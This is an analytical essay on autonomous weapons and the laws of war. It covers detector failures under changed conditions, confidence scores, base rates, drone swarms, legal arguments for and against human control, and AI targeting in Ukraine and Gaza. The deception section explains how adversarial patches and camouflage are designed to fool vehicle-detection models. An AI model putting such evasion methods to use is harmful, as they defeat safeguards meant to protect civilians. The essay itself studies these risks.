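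General-purpose models have the same problem. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on new military footage from France and Norway. The best had an average precision of about 29% at finding people and vehicles. On a stricter version of the measure, none exceeded 10% for small objects seen from the air. These scores understate the models' usefulness, because a correct detection could count as a miss if the marked area left out a tank's barrel. The models also had not been trained on military footage, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still essential.

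Training a model for one kind of change can also make it worse at handling another. After one model was trained on civilian drone footage from China, its average precision rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on the aerial footage but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on footage filmed from the ground.

*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested models that look for whatever objects a user names in words. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. F1 was 0.53 on one collection of aerial images and 0.12 on another. Results improved about fifteenfold when the models had to choose from about three categories instead of 80. A commander could therefore list only the objects likely to be in an area, but that would leave out an unlikely object whose presence should stop the attack.

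Developers can reduce the losses in performance if they obtain pictures of the new conditions in time. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had learned to find cars in one region and then had to find them in another, with different roads, vehicles and light. The researchers generated artificial pictures of the new region and improved the results by 4% to 23%. Their method needs real pictures of the new region, labelled to show whether they contain a vehicle, so it is more useful for a planned deployment than for a change an hour after launch.

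None of these studies tested people on the same pictures and under the same time limit as the models. They show that models can lose much of their accuracy when conditions change, but not that people would lose less. A tired analyst would know that a picture was dark, but might also miss most of the people in it.

### Why a confidence score can mislead

A model that gave low confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions could alert a human operator or break off an attack. Many models do not reliably give low scores in such conditions, partly because of how they calculate them.

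A typical classifier gives each category a number and converts the numbers into percentages. If it has only two categories, tank and army truck, the formula is:

confidence in "tank" = exp(tank score) / (exp(tank score) + exp(truck score))

Suppose a picture of a combine harvester scores 4 for tank and 1 for truck. The formula gives about 95% confidence that it is a tank. If the scores were −1 and −4, because the picture resembled neither category, the result would still be 95%, since only the difference between the scores matters. The figure means that the model scored the harvester as more like a tank than a truck, but a user could easily read it as a 95% chance that the object is a tank.

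Developers can add a category for "something else" or make the system reject pictures that differ too much from its training data. Both help, but developers still have to find suitable examples of "something else" and decide how much difference is too much. Rejecting more pictures also means missing more real targets.

Hua's argument that learning systems adapt to uncertainty is weakest here. One of its examples, AlphaGo Zero, became better than any person at the board game Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go never changed, and the program learned after every game whether it had won. MonoRace also practised in simulation, where a computer could score every attempt. A munition that hits the wrong truck usually destroys itself, and its developers may not find out for months, if ever, that the truck was civilian. Hua accepts that learning systems can be hard to predict and explain.

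### Deception

Unlike weather, an enemy tries to make a model fail. Besides branches and netting, the enemy can use an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to disrupt a particular kind of model. To make one, the enemy tries many small changes to a pattern and keeps those that lower the model's score for the real object. People can usually still recognize a vehicle with the patch on it.

*ARMOR* (2026) combined such patches with simulated bad weather in aerial pictures. In this weather, a patch lowered an ordinary model's confidence from 0.47 to 0.23, and that of a model with extra training from 0.65 to about 0.34. Systems commonly ignore detections below 0.50, so the ordinary model would have missed a typical vehicle in bad weather even without a patch. In one test, a model with the defence that *ARMOR* proposes had a confidence of 0.90 without an attack and at least 0.71 with one. Attackers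 can improve as well. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses image-editing models to design camouflage that matches a vehicle's surroundings.

Hiding a tank mostly protects the tank, but deception that makes a weapon strike the wrong thing is more dangerous to civilians. These tests did not measure that kind of deception. For example, an enemy could put a radar transmitter beside an apartment block or a decoy tank in a farmyard, or use a false satellite signal to send a weapon to the wrong village. People fall for decoys too, but different people tend to make different mistakes, while a pattern that fools one weapon will probably fool every other weapon that uses the same model.

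### Groups of drones

When drones respond to each other, the group can behave in ways that nobody programmed into any one drone. Four autonomous drones raced together at the January 2026 event in Abu Dhabi. According to Khaleej Times, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course, and the fourth finished cleanly. Each drone's conditions changed because others were flying too, although this was a race and not a military swarm.

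A group of drones can also have a very different error rate from its members, which testing a single drone would not reveal. Suppose each of ten drones has a 2% chance of mistaking a particular farm vehicle for a military one, and their mistakes are independent. If the group attacks whenever any drone raises an alert, the chance of a wrongful attack is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If at least two drones must raise an alert, it is about 1.6%.

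Now suppose each drone needs less evidence to report a tank once a neighbour has reported one. One drone misidentifies a tractor as a tank, a second then classifies a blurred image as a tank when it would otherwise have ignored it, and those two reports are enough for a third drone to report a tank too. Every drone has followed its program, but the group's confidence has risen without new evidence. The Patriot operators near Karbala reinforced each other's mistake in much the same way.

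### How returning civilians change a model's reliability

A model can become less reliable even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in testing. Suppose a recogniser detects 99% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. If a share p of the vehicles in an area is military, the share of its alerts that are correct is:

0.99p / (0.99p + 0.02(1 − p))

The top of the fraction counts correct alerts, and the bottom counts all alerts. For 10,000 vehicles, the results are:

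| Share of vehicles that are military | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 100 | 98% |
| 5% | 495 | 190 | 72% |
| 1% | 99 | 198 | 33% |

The first row might describe a front line that civilians have left. When they return and only 5% of vehicles are military, more than a quarter of the alerts are wrong, even though the model has not changed. Its overall accuracy falls only from 98.5% to about 98%, because it still labels most civilian vehicles correctly. A commander who relied on overall accuracy would miss the larger share of false alerts.

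The recogniser would have to flag only about 0.1% of civilian vehicles by mistake, instead of 2%, for 98% of its alerts to be correct again. Its false-alarm rate may well rise, because returning families bring tractors, trailers and overloaded vans that the developers never tested it on. If the rate doubled to 4%, only 57% of alerts would be correct.

A person looking at one vehicle at a time would have the same difficulty. But someone who knows that families are coming home can demand more evidence before each strike or call off the attack. Designers could also program a machine to detect this change. In the example, the recogniser flags about half of all vehicles before the civilians return and about 7% afterwards, so the weapon could suspend its attack if the rate of alerts dropped suddenly. This safeguard would work only if designers had thought of it and the weapon scanned enough vehicles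 to detect the drop before it struck one.

### What a munition can carry

The strongest AI models run in data centres, but a munition that has lost its connection can use only its onboard computer. Good results from a large model therefore do not show what a weapon will do once the enemy jams its link.

Liezenga and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at recognition in military footage. *TinyVLM* (2026) reports that leading vision-language models, which connect pictures with descriptions in words, need between 200 megabytes and 2 gigabytes of memory, too much for microcontrollers, which are small, cheap chips. This limits cheap drones more than expensive munitions, which could carry more powerful computers.

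Processing speed is another constraint. *From the Laboratory to Real-World Application* (Schuler, Dewald and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between accuracy and processing time in small vision-language models for mobile robots. If a model needs two seconds to interpret a picture, a drone flying at MonoRace's top speed of about 102 kilometres per hour will travel about 57 metres before it gets the answer.

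MonoRace could run on a tiny computer because its task was narrow. Working out why a crowd has gathered beside a truck probably requires a broader model. The ICRC wrote in 2019 that machines have no understanding of meaning or context. That claim is harder to defend for large models that can describe a scene and answer questions about it, but it still fits a small detector that can only output "vehicle".

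Large models may not be good at aerial pictures either. Fang and colleagues found that several general models, including a version of Google's Gemini, did poorly when asked whether an aerial picture contained a car. Such models have improved quickly since 2025, so that result may be out of date. If newer models do better, decision-support systems and weapons that still have a connection would benefit first.

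### Surrender and other untested changes

The tests above measure whether a model can find a person or classify a vehicle, which is only part of applying the law. Liezenga and colleagues used two labels, "person" and "vehicle", and say that a human operator would still have to assess the threat. A model could get a perfect score on their test without being able to distinguish a soldier who is firing from one who is surrendering.

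None of the studies measured how well a model recognises surrender, or how often it would mistake another gesture for one. Missing a surrender could kill a protected person, and false detections would give the enemy an easy way to stop an attack. Researchers could film actors surrendering, just as one of the rescue datasets used actors to represent injured and lost people. But actors raising their hands in good light may look quite unlike exhausted soldiers crawling out of a trench, which would be another distribution shift.

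It is even harder to test whether a machine can identify civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives an example of two thefts from a military base that differ only in the thief's purpose, so no amount of training on aerial pictures would teach a machine to tell them apart. A test would have to include intelligence about the thief as well as pictures, and lawyers would have to agree on the right answer before anyone could score it.

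When changes are unexpected, the most important ability is recognising that an unfamiliar event should stop an attack, and researchers have not measured that either. Testers could keep some events secret from the developers, such as a funeral procession joining a military road or a flood driving families onto it, and record whether the weapon broke off the attack. To compare the weapon with people, they would have to give people the same information and the same few seconds. People might miss the procession too, as many police officers missed the gun in the simulated traffic stop.

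## If machines comply better, should people still decide?

If testers ran that comparison and the weapon did better than the people, requiring a person to approve every strike might lead to more unlawful strikes. Russia's claim about operator error depends on this kind of argument, which several legal scholars have worked out in more detail.

The argument is that an attack stays lawful only if whoever directs it has accurate information in time to act on it, and people in combat often take in new information badly. Machines handle it better in some attacks, or eventually will, so requiring human involvement in those attacks can lower compliance with IHL.

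The starting point is right but incomplete. At Grdelica, the crew dropped the second bomb even though they already knew about the train, so accurate information was not enough to stop them. Psychological evidence suggests that people under stress often respond poorly to new information, although nobody has reliably measured how often they make this mistake in combat. Most of the dispute is about when machines comply better and whether people should then stop deciding.

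### Why a ban might cost civilian lives

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) responds to Human Rights Watch's call to ban autonomous weapons. Its argument starts from the duty to choose the means of attack likely to cause the least civilian harm without giving up military advantage. An autonomous weapon might be that means, because it might have better sensors than the available human-controlled weapons, or decide better than a person in surroundings that are very dangerous or change rapidly. If a treaty banned it, an attacker could lawfully use a weapon likely to harm more civilians, as long as the expected harm was not excessive. A ban meant to protect civilians might therefore lead to more civilian deaths.

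The same duty can also rule out an AWS. In Schmitt and Thurnher's view, the law forbids using one if a human-controlled weapon would cause less harm, be as likely to succeed and not put its operator at significant risk.

They were writing about possible weapons, since they thought none had yet gone beyond the design stage. The roboticist Ronald Arkin was more confident, for reasons Trabucco and Heller summarise in *Beyond the Ban* (2022). A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait and collect more information before firing. It will eventually see better than a person, and it feels no fear, anger or exhaustion. It does not distort new information to fit existing beliefs, as the Vincennes crew may have done. It combines information from more sources faster than a person does, and it could report violations by the soldiers it works with. Arkin thinks using such machines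 could become a moral requirement.

The ability to wait is probably the most valuable of these, but it doesn't require an autonomous weapon. A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board, so its operator can also hold fire without risking their own life. The benefit comes from taking the person out of danger, and that person can still make the decision. Even a machine can't always wait safely, because delay may endanger the people it protects. The team behind the Kabul strike was safe in Qatar but feared for the people at the airport, and there would be the same reason for an AWS guarding a ship or a convoy to fire early.

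### The truck and the grass cutters

Trabucco and Heller complain that both sides argue about what machines can do but rarely compare them with soldiers. They propose identifying the mental tasks that each rule of IHL requires. Researchers would then measure how well machines and soldiers do those tasks now, estimate how much each could improve, and work out which would comply better in which situations.

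They illustrate this with two scenarios. In one, a civilian truck full of building supplies is parked in an area where enemy forces are operating. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, a soldier or machine must recognise that it is a civilian truck, not a gun emplacement, a tank or a military truck, and that it is carrying supplies for civilian use and not, for example, ammunition.

The other scenario comes from the war in Afghanistan. A group of women and girls were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where American forces had come under attack before. An attacker had to recognise that they wore civilian clothing with no military sign, were cutting grass rather than digging, and held sickles rather than rifles. American soldiers inferred hostile intent from the earlier attacks and took the sickles for guns. They also took the group for men because they saw no headscarves, which the women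 were using to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one person and injured four, all aged six to 17.

Trabucco and Heller point to experiments in which people who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. A machine would not make that mistake. They also cite a security system that identifies types of weapon with nearly 95% accuracy, but it scans people as they pass through a doorway or turnstile. Identifying a weapon there is much easier than telling a sickle from a rifle across a field.

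Being better at most of the tasks is also not enough to make a machine better at complying with the law. Suppose a machine gets each of the first three questions about the truck right 99% of the time, but the question about its load only 60% of the time. A soldier gets the first three right 90% of the time and the load 85% of the time, perhaps because an informant has described it. These figures are invented, and I treat the four answers as independent:

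- machine: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60 = 58%
- soldier: 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 62%

The machine does better than a person on three of the four tasks but gets the whole assessment right less often. Better cameras would also help least with the last task, because they can't show what is under a tarpaulin or whether cement is for a school or a bunker.

Trabucco and Heller accept that machine judgement lags behind human judgement. They would let an AWS attack only categories of target that are unquestionably lawful, which they say would essentially guarantee compliance with distinction. That claim is too strong, because the weapon would still have to recognise those targets, and a tank crew can surrender, which would make attacking them unlawful. The attack would also have to be proportionate.

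### Does speed help when the meaning is unclear?

If someone fired a shot near the grass cutters and one of the women ran towards the soldiers, a machine could detect her movement in a fraction of a second and calculate when she would reach them. It would then have to judge whether she was attacking, fleeing or asking for help.

Fast processing helps when the answer is already in the data and a person would take too long to find it. The Vincennes' displays showed the airliner's altitude throughout. Speed helps much less when the answer isn't in the data, because the machine reaches the point of uncertainty sooner. It could use the time saved to keep collecting data, but only if its designers have programmed it to wait.

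Heller thinks meaning matters less than critics assume, because many rules depend on what people visibly do. Soldiers can attack an enemy in uniform without knowing whether he wants to fight. If he raises his hands, they must treat him as surrendering even if they suspect a trick. Heller thinks machines are good at recognising such signs.

Heller tests this on an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine might be better at recognising the toys, and at understanding her if she shouts in a foreign language. But he accepts that if the guns look real and her words are unclear, a person would be better at understanding why she is afraid and seeing that the children are playing. He adds that the soldier may be a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die. A person in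 that state may fail to use these abilities.

This is a good answer to anyone who compares machines with an ideal soldier, but it doesn't show that visible signs are easy to interpret. States disagree about what a white flag means, and an unconscious soldier is protected without making any sign.

Other changes come from the wider war rather than the target's behaviour. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that an attack on a command post brings a greater military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. They suggest that a commander could program a limit on the expected civilian harm for each type of target, such as one civilian for a tank during intense fighting. Software might later raise the limit for a tank that was part of a large group or heading for the front. But if the enemy's army collapsed overnight, the old limit would be too high even if every sensor worked perfectly,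 and someone would have to lower it. Schmitt and Thurnher expected people to keep making the proportionality decisions for the immediate future.

### Person, machine or both?

Heller's 2023 article drew replies from the legal scholar Marta Bo and from Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who study the ethics of war, and he answered them in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Bo had objected that armed forces mostly combine people with machines, so the important question is how they set up those teams. Heller partly agrees, but thinks the answer still depends on the machine. He argues that people should stay in the loop if its recommendations are unreliable and leave it if they are reliable, because people may reject good advice.

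That rule leaves out how the two decisions combine. Suppose software mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones, while a tired gunner mistakes 10%. The software recognises 95% of military vehicles and the gunner 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the results for 1,000 vehicles of each kind are:

| Who can order a strike | Civilian vehicles struck | Military vehicles struck |
|---|---|---|
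| Gunner alone | 100 | 800 |
| Software alone | 20 | 950 |
| Only both together | 2 | 760 |
| Either one | 118 | 990 |

A person can be much worse than the machine at recognizing civilian vehicles and still make its attacks safer for civilians. The gunner is five times as likely as the software to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, yet giving the gunner a veto reduces the number of civilian vehicles struck from 20 to two. If the gunner made all the same mistakes as the software, the veto would save none of the 20, but it would not put any others at risk.

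Human involvement can make things worse in other ways. A law might require people to find the targets themselves, or let them strike when the software advises against it. Approval also takes time, so a street that was empty when the software checked it may have people in it when the weapon hits. If a person rejects a lawful strike by a precise drone, the army may shell the target with artillery instead.

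The argument that machines comply better is therefore a stronger objection to making people choose every target than to letting them reject targets. The veto also stops 190 of the lawful strikes the software would have carried out. Stopping lawful strikes could be fatal for a ship under missile attack, which is a good reason to let its guns fire automatically. But that reason is more about the crew's survival than about compliance with IHL.

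### Does an advantage in one attack carry over to another?

Heller would allow an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it could comply with international humanitarian law there at least as well as soldiers, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He expects autonomous weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in some fighting in the air and at sea. In close combat in dense cities, he thinks they may take decades to meet it, or may never do so.

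This test is reasonable when the situation stays the same. But suppose a state shows that its weapon outperforms soldiers against vehicles in an empty desert, and then refugees arrive during the attack. The state has not shown how the weapon performs when refugees are present.

Some more invented figures show how quickly the advantage could disappear. In the empty desert, the machine wrongly assesses 1% of the vehicles it meets and soldiers 4%. Once refugees have arrived, the machine gets 20% wrong and soldiers 8%. If a share s of the encounters takes place after the refugees arrive, the error rates in percent are:

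- machine: 1 + 19s
- soldiers: 4 + 4s

These are equal when s is 0.2, so the machine makes fewer mistakes overall only if less than a fifth of its encounters come after the change. A state that applied Heller's test properly would therefore need evidence about the situations an attack could turn into, or a reliable way to stop the weapon when it left the conditions covered by the evidence.

### Certification instead of control

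Many critics of autonomous weapons want a legal requirement of "meaningful human control". The term has no agreed definition, but Heller discusses three conditions that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of experts, proposed in 2014. A person must understand the target area and be able to react to any change or unanticipated situation. They must have enough time to deliberate about the target, and they must be able to stop the attack quickly.

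Heller thinks people cannot do this in fast combat. They trust machines too much or too little, and their attention fails when they have to switch suddenly from watching to deciding. Groups of drones would make the task impossible. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who have studied air-defence systems, think the law should require the conditions for meaningful control and prohibit weapons that do not meet them. Heller answers that such a law makes sense only if losing control would lead to more unnecessary death and destruction.

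Heller prefers "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from the engineer M.L. Cummings. Before an attack, people would select a lawful target or type of target and make sure the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. Because the people who certify a weapon have time to reason, consult others and sleep, Heller expects them to make fewer mistakes than someone deciding during the fighting.

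Certifiers are calmer but know less about conditions at the time of the strike. This matters more in a case like Djakovica, where someone grew suspicious of the convoy's size only during the attack, than in one like Grdelica, where better timing could have kept the train out of danger. A certifier could have programmed a limit on convoy size, but only if they had foreseen that refugees might travel in large convoys.

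Schmitt and Thurnher recognise that commanders may base a weapon's limits on daily habits observed in the target area, which can change after launch. The longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of a result the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use it. They suggest that future weapons might let people adjust the limits remotely, for example after reports of displaced civilians.

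Remote adjustment would avoid some of the problems with control that worry Heller. An officer who learns that refugees are approaching could order 20 weapons to stay out of a valley without judging 20 separate targets. But the order would not get through if the enemy had jammed the connection. Another weakness of certification is that a mistake affects everyone who uses the certified weapon. A bad target profile could affect thousands of munitions, not just one crew as a gunner's poor judgement would.

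### Is the comparison fair?

Bo doubts that anyone can compare people with machines properly without clear benchmarks for human decisions and statistics on human targeting errors. She also argues that a machine that is accurate on one sample of data may not be accurate in new circumstances. Schwarz and Renic add that developers often build and test these systems with limited, artificial or inappropriate data.

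Heller replies that laboratory studies show what mistakes soldiers are likely to make, and that armies cannot train soldiers for every circumstance either. Armies can train machines in far more situations, because machines do not need food, sleep or time at home. Training machines also doesn't require reproducing the fear of death, which affects soldiers' decisions but can't be safely recreated in an exercise.

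These are real advantages, but more practice helps only if it includes something like the situation that later occurs. A million simulated attacks without refugees would leave a machine no better prepared for refugees. Soldiers also lack training for many situations, but they may realise that something is strange, as Klein's fire lieutenant did. Nobody has measured whether soldiers or machines would more often stop an attack for that reason.

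Heller is also inconsistent about who has to prove what. He says the state must show that its weapon complies at least as well as soldiers do. But when Bo and Schwarz and Renic raise problems with data and testing, he objects that they have not shown that the equivalent problems with soldiers are less serious, and he appeals to common sense. By his own standard, missing evidence should count against using the weapon.

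Schwarz and Renic also object that machines have no conception of the value of a life or the horror of a violent death, an objection that better data could not answer. Heller asks why letting such machines kill should make war more violent. If machines did kill fewer civilians, he thinks rejecting them would mean accepting more deaths so that people could do the killing. He calls his own view a prediction that evidence could refute, and accuses his critics of taking human superiority on faith.

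People who want humans to decide even if machines comply better need to explain why that preference should outweigh the lives machines could save. But armed forces rarely have to choose between the two, since they can often use a machine to find mistakes and still let a person refuse to strike.

### Could perfect compliance make war worse?

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, give a different reason for keeping people in the decision, which applies even if machines follow IHL better than soldiers do. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so soldiers and commanders can always decide not to attack. An AWS might instead strike every lawful target it finds.

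They discuss a story George Orwell told about the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell chose not to shoot at him, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". No rule of IHL protected the soldier, so a machine that attacked everyone it was allowed to attack would have fired.

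Restraint of this kind can also protect civilians, because the proportionality rule allows some civilian harm. Suppose an army finds 100 lawful targets, and a lawful strike on each would kill 0.5 civilians on average. Soldiers attack 60 of them, killing 30 civilians, and also carry out five unlawful attacks that kill two civilians each, for a total of 40 deaths. A machine never breaks the law but attacks all 100 targets and kills 50 civilians. The figures are invented, but they show how an army could comply better with IHL and still kill more civilians.

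Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in harm could outweigh the loss of human choice. They also accept that their argument would be weaker if developers could build machines that showed restraint, although they see few signs that states plan to build them.

Some restraint would be easy to program. A commander could limit a weapon to three strikes, or to tanks moving towards the front. Schmitt and Thurnher expect armed forces to set stricter limits than the law requires, partly because nobody would be supervising the weapon. Mercy like Orwell's is much harder to specify in advance, because he responded to something no commander would have thought to list. But soldiers also act on anger and revenge, and Shany and Shereshevsky do not show how often soldiers' freedom to choose leads to mercy instead.

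They see an important difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, because a person using a decision-support system can still decide not to strike. That is true only if the person has enough time to consider the decision. Software that finds targets faster than people could may also increase the number of lawful attacks, even if a person approves each one.

### Does the law regulate effects or also require human judgement?

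In their 2021 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and colleagues distinguish two readings of IHL that underlie much of this dispute. Under the first, what matters is whether an attack's effects stay within the limits on harm to protected people and objects. Under the second, people must also exercise judgement in applying those limits.

Suppose an officer approves 50 targets without reading the files, and the software is right about every one. If only effects matter, the attacks may still be lawful, provided the software's checks were good enough to count as verification. If the law also requires human judgement, the attacks are unlawful because nobody exercised any.

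The claim that human involvement is sufficient therefore means different things on the two readings. On the effects reading, it is sufficient if people and machines together can be expected to keep an attack within the law's limits as conditions change. A person is needed only where a machine alone could not do this. On the judgement reading, a person must make the required legal judgements with enough information and time, and the attack must also stay within the law's limits. A machine acting alone would fail this test even with a perfect record, and so would a conscientious person whose judgement was unreasonable.

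Additional Protocol I gives some support to both sides. Its rules on distinction and proportionality mostly specify which attacks are forbidden, not how the attacker must decide. But Article 57 imposes duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which most naturally means people. Deciding whether civilian harm is excessive also involves a value judgement.

Schmitt and Thurnher combine elements of the two readings. They think people must make these subjective judgements but can do so when they program or launch the weapon. The software then applies the limits they have chosen, and breaks off the attack or requests guidance when it reaches one. The legal test would be whether the commander's decision to use the weapon was reasonable. On this view, the remaining dispute is about when people must make these judgements, as is the disagreement between the ICRC and Sari over activation.

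Existing law provides a weaker basis for requiring human judgement at the moment of each strike. Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit rule requiring it in IHL and think it is hard to argue that current law prohibits autonomous weapons altogether. They suggest relying on the Martens clause, which applies "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. But they warn that states may reject duties derived from such general principles. The ICRC met strong opposition in 2009 when it used the principles of humanity and military necessity to argue for limits on the force used even against lawful targets. Shany and Shereshevsky find more support for a requirement of human control in human rights law.

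On the most defensible view of current law, people must make the legal judgements, but they don't always have to make them during the attack. If they make them earlier, they must have good reason to think those judgements will still hold when the weapon strikes.

### Could the law ever require a machine?

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then a United Nations special rapporteur, raised the possibility that states would have to use autonomous weapons if these complied better than human alternatives. Trabucco and Heller go further and say that states that have such weapons will be legally required to use them in those cases. They rely on the duty in Article 57 to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods.

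That duty could require an attacker to use a machine, but only if the weapon is available and using it would not cause an unreasonable military disadvantage. There would also have to be good evidence that it would cause less civilian harm in this particular attack, and the attack would have to be lawful in every other respect. A fully autonomous weapon would fail that last condition if the law also requires human judgement during the attack.

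The duty also applies to alternatives to the autonomous weapon. If a person could use the same sensors and software and cause no more harm, Article 57 would not require the army to leave the person out. If refugees arrived and the autonomous weapon became more dangerous to civilians than a human-controlled one, the duty would favour the human-controlled weapon.

A legal requirement to use a machine is much easier to justify if the machine can only stop a strike. Suppose a bomber already carries software that can detect a train approaching a bridge and steer the bomb away, and the software rarely raises false alarms. A commander who switched it off for no good reason would probably have failed to take a feasible precaution. The crew would still choose the target and decide whether to attack, and the software would handle the last few seconds, when the crew could not react in time.

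## What do recent wars show about people in the decision?

In Ukraine, software controls the last seconds of some drone attacks, but it is designed to complete the strike rather than prevent it. Software also recommended targets in Gaza and helped American officers prepare target lists for the 2026 war with Iran. Reuters (2026) lists these three wars and the one in Sudan as conflicts in which armed forces have used "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons", but people made very different decisions in them. A Ukrainian pilot may pick out one vehicle seconds before impact, while American commanders approved a building in Iran as a target because of a database entry that had been wrong for years.

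### Ukraine: finishing an attack without a link

Many of the drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view drones, which carry explosives and fly into their target. The pilot sits several kilometres away, watches live video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. A jammer disrupts the radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming works best near the target, because radio signals weaken roughly with the square of the distance.

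Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from a tank carrying a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. Because signal strength falls with the square of distance, the noise reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the pilot's commands. When the drone is 100 metres from the tank, the noise is 10,000 times as strong. Changing frequencies and using better antennas help, but the link is still most likely to fail just before impact. Hills and trees can also block the signal as the drone descends.

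Onboard guidance gets around this problem. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone stores what that part of the picture looks like, finds it again in each new frame and steers towards it. The drone then needs no further commands, like a fire-and-forget missile. The drone is not an AWS, because the pilot has already chosen the target.

At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres to a vehicle in 18 seconds. In that time the crew could climb out and surrender, or an ambulance could stop beside them. A pilot who has lost the link can't see this or call off the strike. The onboard computer might also lose sight of the vehicle behind smoke and lock onto a similar one. A jammed drone without onboard guidance would often miss, so the guidance makes more attacks succeed, including some that a pilot with a working link would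 have stopped.

Autonomous navigation seems to make drones much more accurate. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimates that it raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An attack that would have taken eight or nine drones may take one or two. Her estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and a drone that hit the vehicle its pilot chose would count as a success even if the pilot chose the wrong vehicle.

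Such drones were rare at first. Bondar reports that about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or 0.5%, had AI. Use has probably grown a lot since then. In July 2025, the company Auterion announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year.

The evidence for drones that select their own targets is weaker. New Scientist reported in 2023 that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had found and attacked targets on its own, on a small scale. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI. The first claim comes from a manufacturer and the second from an enemy, and neither is easy to verify from wreckage. An investigator who finds a powerful computer in a crashed drone can tell what the drone might have been able to do, but not whether a pilot had marked the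 target. If no pilot had, the drone could have struck a vehicle nobody had looked at.

Both armies also use an alternative to onboard guidance, a drone that unspools a thin optical fibre behind it. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The fibre adds weight, can snag or break, and limits where the drone can fly. But when such a drone is available and would work equally well, an attacker finds it harder to claim that keeping a person in contact was not feasible.

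Keeping a pilot in contact with a drone protects civilians only if the pilot wants to spare them. In May 2025 the United Nations commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder by using drones against civilians in and around Kherson. The operators were watching live video and could have stopped the attacks, so they had the information and the ability to intervene that supporters of human control ask for.

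### Gaza: seconds to approve, hours before the strike

In Gaza, the main questions concern software that recommends targets to people. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about one such system for *'Lavender'*, an investigation published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants and, early in the war, marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

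According to these officers, the army checked a sample of a few hundred of Lavender's suspects, found that about 90% were correctly identified, and then allowed the list to be used widely. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man with the same name as a militant.

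Conditions could also change after approval. The officers described a third system, Where's Daddy?, that alerted them when a suspect entered his family home. Sometimes the bombing came hours later, without another check, and killed the family after the suspect had left. A December 2024 New York Times investigation, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, also found that the military sometimes struck several hours after last locating its target.

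Suppose a man who has come home has a 20% chance of leaving in each hour that follows. The chance that he is still there after four hours is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The danger to his family has not changed, but the attack is now more likely than not to bring no military advantage. If he has gone, the house may not be a military objective. A phone call or another look from a drone just before the strike could help more than a longer review four hours earlier.

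Estimates of how many civilians were at home could also be out of date. The newspaper found that the military often relied on a statistical model based mainly on phone use across a neighbourhood, instead of watching the building itself. Such a model can be badly wrong about a house where three displaced families have just arrived, even if it is roughly right for the whole district.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and of the military's own rules. It also told the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas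 attack of 7 October 2023 but that its forces had followed the law.

The military and the officers disagree partly about what to call the software and partly about what analysts did with it. On the second point, the military describes its rules, while the officers describe what happened in practice. A written rule can require an independent check even if officers under pressure spend only 20 seconds on it. Records of how long each review took and how many recommendations analysts rejected would help settle the matter, but the military has not published them. The accounts of approval times therefore rest on a few anonymous people, who may not be typical of everyone who approved strikes.

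### Iran: the school in Minab

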